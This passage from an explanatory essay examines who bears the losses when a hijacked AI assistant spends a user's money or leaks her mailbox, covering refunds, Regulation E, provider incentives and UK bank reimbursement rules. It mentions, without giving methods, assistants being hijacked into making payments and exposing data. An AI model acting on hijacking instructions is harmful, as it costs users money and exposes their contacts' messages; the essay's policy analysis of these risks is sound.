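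### Who bears the loss

When a hijacked assistant spends money, the user bears the loss until someone refunds it. The shop, the card company or the provider often covers fraudulent purchases, as Anthropic did after the thefts of Claude sessions. Refunds for bank transfers are less certain. In the United States, Regulation E limits how much a consumer can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, but it generally doesn't treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means to use the account. The rule was written with people in mind, so it is unclear whether a bank could refuse Ruth a refund because she gave those means to her dot.

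When the assistant leaks data, there is usually nothing to refund. The leak harms Ruth and the colleagues and friends whose messages were in her mailbox. The provider may face lawsuits, fines or lost customers, but these are uncertain and may come years later.

A provider therefore bears only part of the loss, which weakens its reason to restrict access. Suppose, using invented figures, that each year stricter default settings would prevent $3 of losses per user but cost the provider $1 per user in lost subscriptions. The provider would gain financially only if it bore more than a third of the losses.

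This may help explain where companies have put their effort. OpenAI says it trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. That is a large expense, but it makes the model harder to fool without taking anything away from users. Narrower access makes the assistant less useful, and OpenAI leaves much of the decision about access to users, which Willison calls an unfair burden to place on almost any of them.

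Providers already have some incentive to limit what a hijacked assistant can do. OpenAI could lose many subscribers after one large theft, and Anthropic gave up some usefulness by keeping most of its own connectors read-only. But the risk of losing reputation is easier to ignore than a bill. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both have a direct reason to hold a suspicious payment. A rule that made the assistant's provider pay part of the losses from a hijack would give it the same reason to ask whether Ruth's dot needs permission to send money at all.
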